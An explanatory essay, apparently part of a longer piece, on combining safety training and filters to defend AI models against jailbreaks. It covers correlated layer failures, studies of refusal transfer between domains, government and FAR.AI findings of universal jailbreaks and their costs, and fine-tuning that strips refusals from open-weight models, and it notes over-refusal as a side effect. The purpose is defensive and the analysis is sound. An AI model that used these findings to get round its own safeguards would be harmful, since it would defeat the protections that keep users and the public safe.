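When a filter is added to a model, the share of attacks that succeed depends on how many of the attacks that get past the model also get past the filter. For example, if 200 of 1,000 attacks get past the model and the filter misses 10 of those 200, 1% of all attacks succeed. If it misses 50 of them, 5% succeed. The filter could miss 50 of all 1,000 attacks in both cases, so a developer who tests the filter without the model can't tell the two cases apart.

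Anthropic's first classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, so they missed about 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That figure covers only the attacks in Anthropic's test, which were all in one group of domains.

Reliability engineers have long dealt with failures that share a cause. A simple way to include them is to let $\beta$ run from 0 for independent failures to 1 for failures that coincide as much as possible. If $p$ and $q$ are the two layers' failure rates, the share of attacks that gets past both is

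$$J = (1-\beta)\,pq + \beta \min(p,q)$$

With $\beta$ at 0.25, the example gives 2%, twice the independent figure.

Shared causes of failure matter even more with many layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a case where several techniques each fail 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, five such techniques would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If one shared weakness defeats all five in 0.1% of cases, the combined failure rate is about ten million times higher.

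Developers can't yet look up a realistic value of $\beta$. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven layers of jailbreak defence around one open model. Which pair of layers appeared linked depended on how the researchers labelled the data. The paper also notes that researchers have found correlated errors in language models from different vendors, so buying the filter from another company doesn't guarantee that it will fail independently of the model. The developer should run the same attacks against the model, first alone and then with its filter, and count how many get past both.

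Layers that make independent mistakes stop more attacks than layers that make the same mistakes, but they also refuse more harmless requests. If the model refuses 5% of harmless biology questions and the filter independently blocks 5%, 9.75% of these questions go unanswered. If both make exactly the same mistakes, only 5% do.

### How far global training reaches

Global training is the only option in the table meant to prevent harms nobody listed. Three studies from 2026 test how well safety training carries over to new conditions, and their results are better for global training than their headlines suggest.

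Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with ten prompts for each of seven kinds of harm. Attack success was 14.3% with a single known technique and 71.4% when they combined techniques. These rates match the one and five categories out of seven in which the study reports success, so they seem to be shares of categories breached rather than prompts answered, which makes them rough.

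The seven categories included bioweapons, malware and fraud, which developers almost certainly cover in safety training. So the result belongs in the table's jailbreak column and provides little evidence about subjects developers didn't foresee. Shida and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes harmful answers less likely without removing the model's ability to give them, and that changes to the model alone can't stop combined attacks. Their argument supports adding filters, though they didn't test any.

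Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, trained models on one safety dataset and tested them on it and on four others. According to one of their two judges, Llama-3-8B trained with ordinary DPO gave unsafe answers to 26.6% of prompts from the training benchmark and 28.8% on average across the other four, a difference of only about 2 percentage points.

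The training method mattered much more. Training with Dr.DPO, a DPO variant designed for unreliable preference labels, resulted in unsafe answers to 4.4% of prompts on the training benchmark and 3.7% on the four new ones. This is encouraging for global training, but the new benchmarks contain many familiar kinds of harm. The two judges also don't measure refusals of harmless prompts, so part of the improvement could come from over-refusal.

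Yang and colleagues' own method tries to make safety less sensitive to small changes in the weights. It minimises

$$\max_{\lVert \epsilon_S \rVert \leq \rho} \mathcal{L}(\theta + \epsilon_S)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the preference loss and $\epsilon_S$ is a change of at most size $\rho$ to a chosen set of weights. Suppose one version of the model has a loss of 0.1 that jumps to 0.9 after a small change, and another has a loss of 0.2 that rises only to 0.3. Ordinary training prefers the first, and this method prefers the second.

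They applied these changes to the 1% of neurons most closely tied to safety, although training could still update the whole model. Adding this to DPO reduced unsafe answers on the four other benchmarks from 28.8% to 26.3%, compared with 26.8% when they applied the changes to all weights. Confining the method to the safety neurons therefore lowered the rate by about a further half a point according to this judge and one point according to the other.

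### Refusal can cross from violence to cybercrime

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested whether safety training in one domain transfers to another. They took two models without safety training, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, trained them on prompts about cybercrime and tested them on prompts about violence and physical harm. Their safety score is the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool doesn't flag.

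They conclude that refusal learned on cybercrime doesn't transfer to violence. But in several runs, the models had barely learned to refuse cybercrime requests, so there was almost no learned refusal that could transfer. In one reinforcement learning run, Llama's score rose only from 38.4% to 43.9% on cybercrime, and from 32.9% to 39.5% on violence.

The training data may be the cause. Its labels mark which of two answers is safer, so the preferred answer can still be harmful. In Yang and colleagues' tests, SFT on data from the same family made Llama-3-8B less safe.

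When training on cybercrime improved a model's score on cybercrime, its score on violence improved too. KTO, a method that learns from answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs of answers, raised OLMo's score from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence. Transfer wasn't always this complete. With DPO, OLMo scored up to 17 points lower on violence than on cybercrime.

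The clearest case of safety training spreading beyond its domain comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who had a larger model write answers to the violence prompts and trained the small models to prefer those answers. After reinforcement learning on this data, Llama scored 95.6% on violence and 99.8% on cybercrime, which the data didn't cover.

So refusal can spread between quite different subjects when the training examples teach it clearly. This helps a company worried about harms it forgot to list, but a company that wants to leave cyber unrestricted can expect training on violence to make the model refuse some cyber requests too, much as the toy model predicts. The safety tests, like those in Brito and colleagues' experiment, had no harmless prompts, so some of this transfer may be over-refusal.

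### What government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how protection varies. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Its experts used a publicly known weakness to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes. For a system released six months later, they needed more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak.

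The institute attributes the progress to additional layers, including better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of filters.

It also found that the same model could be much easier to jailbreak outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute notes that some monitors cover only one category of request. Biology may also be easier to protect because fewer harmless requests resemble dangerous ones. Within a single category, the models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak, which matches the uneven refusals found in tests of other subjects.

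A more capable model isn't necessarily better protected. Across the models in a public attack competition, scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. A capable model may be easier to attack if it understands a language that its weaker filter doesn't. In the layering arithmetic, this raises the filter's miss rate on attacks that the model can understand.

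Cybersecurity safeguards have since gained more layers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card lists safety training, a conversation monitor, action against abusive accounts and trust-based access. The institute still found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem.

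The security company Penligent reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but the institute expected further work to uncover similar ones.

That may seem to contradict *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which the research nonprofit FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI used an automated toolkit to recombine known techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It then estimated the cost of finding an attack that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was above $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $58 for Grok 4.5 across all domains, or $24 in cyber alone.

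Both results can be right, because experts who invent new attacks can succeed where a toolkit of known attacks fails. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. Its comparison covers whole products, so it can't separate the effect of the filters from that of the training. But a hundredfold difference in cost matters to attackers with little skill or money.

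*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that developers have made attacks harder by increasingly combining trained models with filters on inputs and outputs. But attackers still succeed at a high rate, and progress against the worst cases has been slow.

### When the developer releases the weights

Most of these protections disappear when anyone can download the model. A user can delete a filter or a steering vector, or remove refusals with a little fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning has undone the best safety training and unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Even methods designed to resist it have held for only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. The developer can't recall or patch downloaded copies.

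Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the pretraining data. They use a classifier to find documents about the dangerous subject, delete them, and train the model on the rest. Users who later remove the model's refusals then gain less, because the model knows less about the subject.

Casper and colleagues find in their survey that filtering training data works best for whole scientific or engineering domains. In several studies, it greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and this protection withstood fine-tuning better than protection added later. Filtering did not protect as durably against simple tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests, or against knowledge of very narrow scientific topics. Results also depend on how developers filter, since one version was ineffective for gpt-oss.

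In a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering the training data took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million documents are dangerous, and a filter removes 95% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It deletes 950 dangerous documents and about 50,000 harmless ones. That is a tiny part of the collection, but if most of the 50,000 are about biology, the model may become noticeably worse at explaining vaccines.

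A prompt can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when given a text that contained the answers. An agent that searches the web might find such a text, although Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a model that lacks knowledge of a subject searches as well as one that has it. A determined user can restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost only tens of dollars, so finding suitable data may be harder than the training itself.

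Cybersecurity is a poor candidate for data filtering because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model trained without any text about software vulnerabilities can't help fix them. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

The choice also depends on what other open models can do. Releasing another open model adds less risk if similar ones are already available, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many small increases can add up to a large one. The AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For a closed model, this gap means that good filters may give defenders several months to use a new ability before attackers can get it cheaply elsewhere.

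### Arguments for confinement and for a global base

Confined training is attractive to a company that wants to restrict dangerous subjects and leave everything else alone, but refusal trained on one subject can spread to another, such as from violence to cybercrime. Filters are more reliable at restricting only the chosen subjects, and global training with a written policy for each subject can also be fairly precise.

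Confined methods also take fewer resources to run and change. But the developer has to list the domains, write the rules, collect look-alikes and test each domain separately, and this work grows with every domain added. Many companies build on a model that its supplier has already trained for safety. They can keep that global training with almost no extra effort, but would have to do work to remove it.

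Speed is a better argument, especially for filters. After outside researchers found a weakness in Fable's cyber filter, Anthropic had a new classifier ready within weeks. But quick changes help only with problems that someone has noticed, and they still need testing. The final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards was unverified, which shows how easily developers can revise safeguards faster than they are tested.

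The main argument for a global base is that nobody can list every harm in advance. A company that confines safety training to biology and cybersecurity has not decided how its model should respond to someone who wants to track political activists or defraud pensioners. Models without safety training offer little protection against such requests. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, 52% to 67% of the base models' answers to harmful prompts were flagged as unsafe.

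Global training has gaps too. In Bugaud's tests, open models that had it still helped with most surveillance requests. A developer who assumes that global training covers everything may never look for such gaps, whereas a confined policy makes its limits explicit. Testing global training by subject is a good way to look for them, but the gaps are a weak reason to do without it, because partial protection against an unlisted harm is better than none. The exception is a product like the bank's customer-service bot, whose list of allowed topics already excludes most unforeseen requests.

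### Choosing for the two-domain assistant

Suppose the assistant faces 1,000 attacks, of which 800 concern biology or cyber and 200 concern other subjects. A model lets through 20% of attacks in subjects where it has safety training and 60% elsewhere, and the filters miss 5%. Assume for now that refusal doesn't spread between subjects. The number of successful attacks would be:

- 280 with training confined to biology and cyber
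- 200 with global training
- 144 to 160 with filters on biology and cyber but no safety training
- 128 to 160 with confined training and filters
- 48 to 80 with global training and filters

The ranges run from the result if failures are independent to the result if they coincide as much as possible. With the filters on, replacing confined training with global training stops another 80 attacks, all outside biology and cyber. If refusal spreads beyond the trained domains, confined training does better than calculated here, and global training's advantage is smaller.

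The counts give every attack equal weight. If one successful biological attack could do more damage than hundreds of frauds, the biology filter is worth more than its share of the total. It should then get the strictest threshold and the most red-teaming, even if few users ask about biology.

Because the company offers the assistant to the public through its own service, it should start from a globally trained model, with look-alikes in the training data. It should then add separate filters for biology and cyber, with fallback where that is safe, so that it can relax the cyber filter for a vetted security firm without changing the biology filter. Conditional steering could be an experimental extra layer, but its results vary too much between models for it to replace a filter.

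If a hospital wants to fine-tune the assistant, the company should host the tuned version, keep both filters running and repeat the tests. If the company plans to publish the weights, it should decide before pretraining, when it can still remove dangerous biology from the data. It has no comparable option for cyber, so it would have to assume that users will remove every refusal and judge whether the model is too capable at attacks to release safely.
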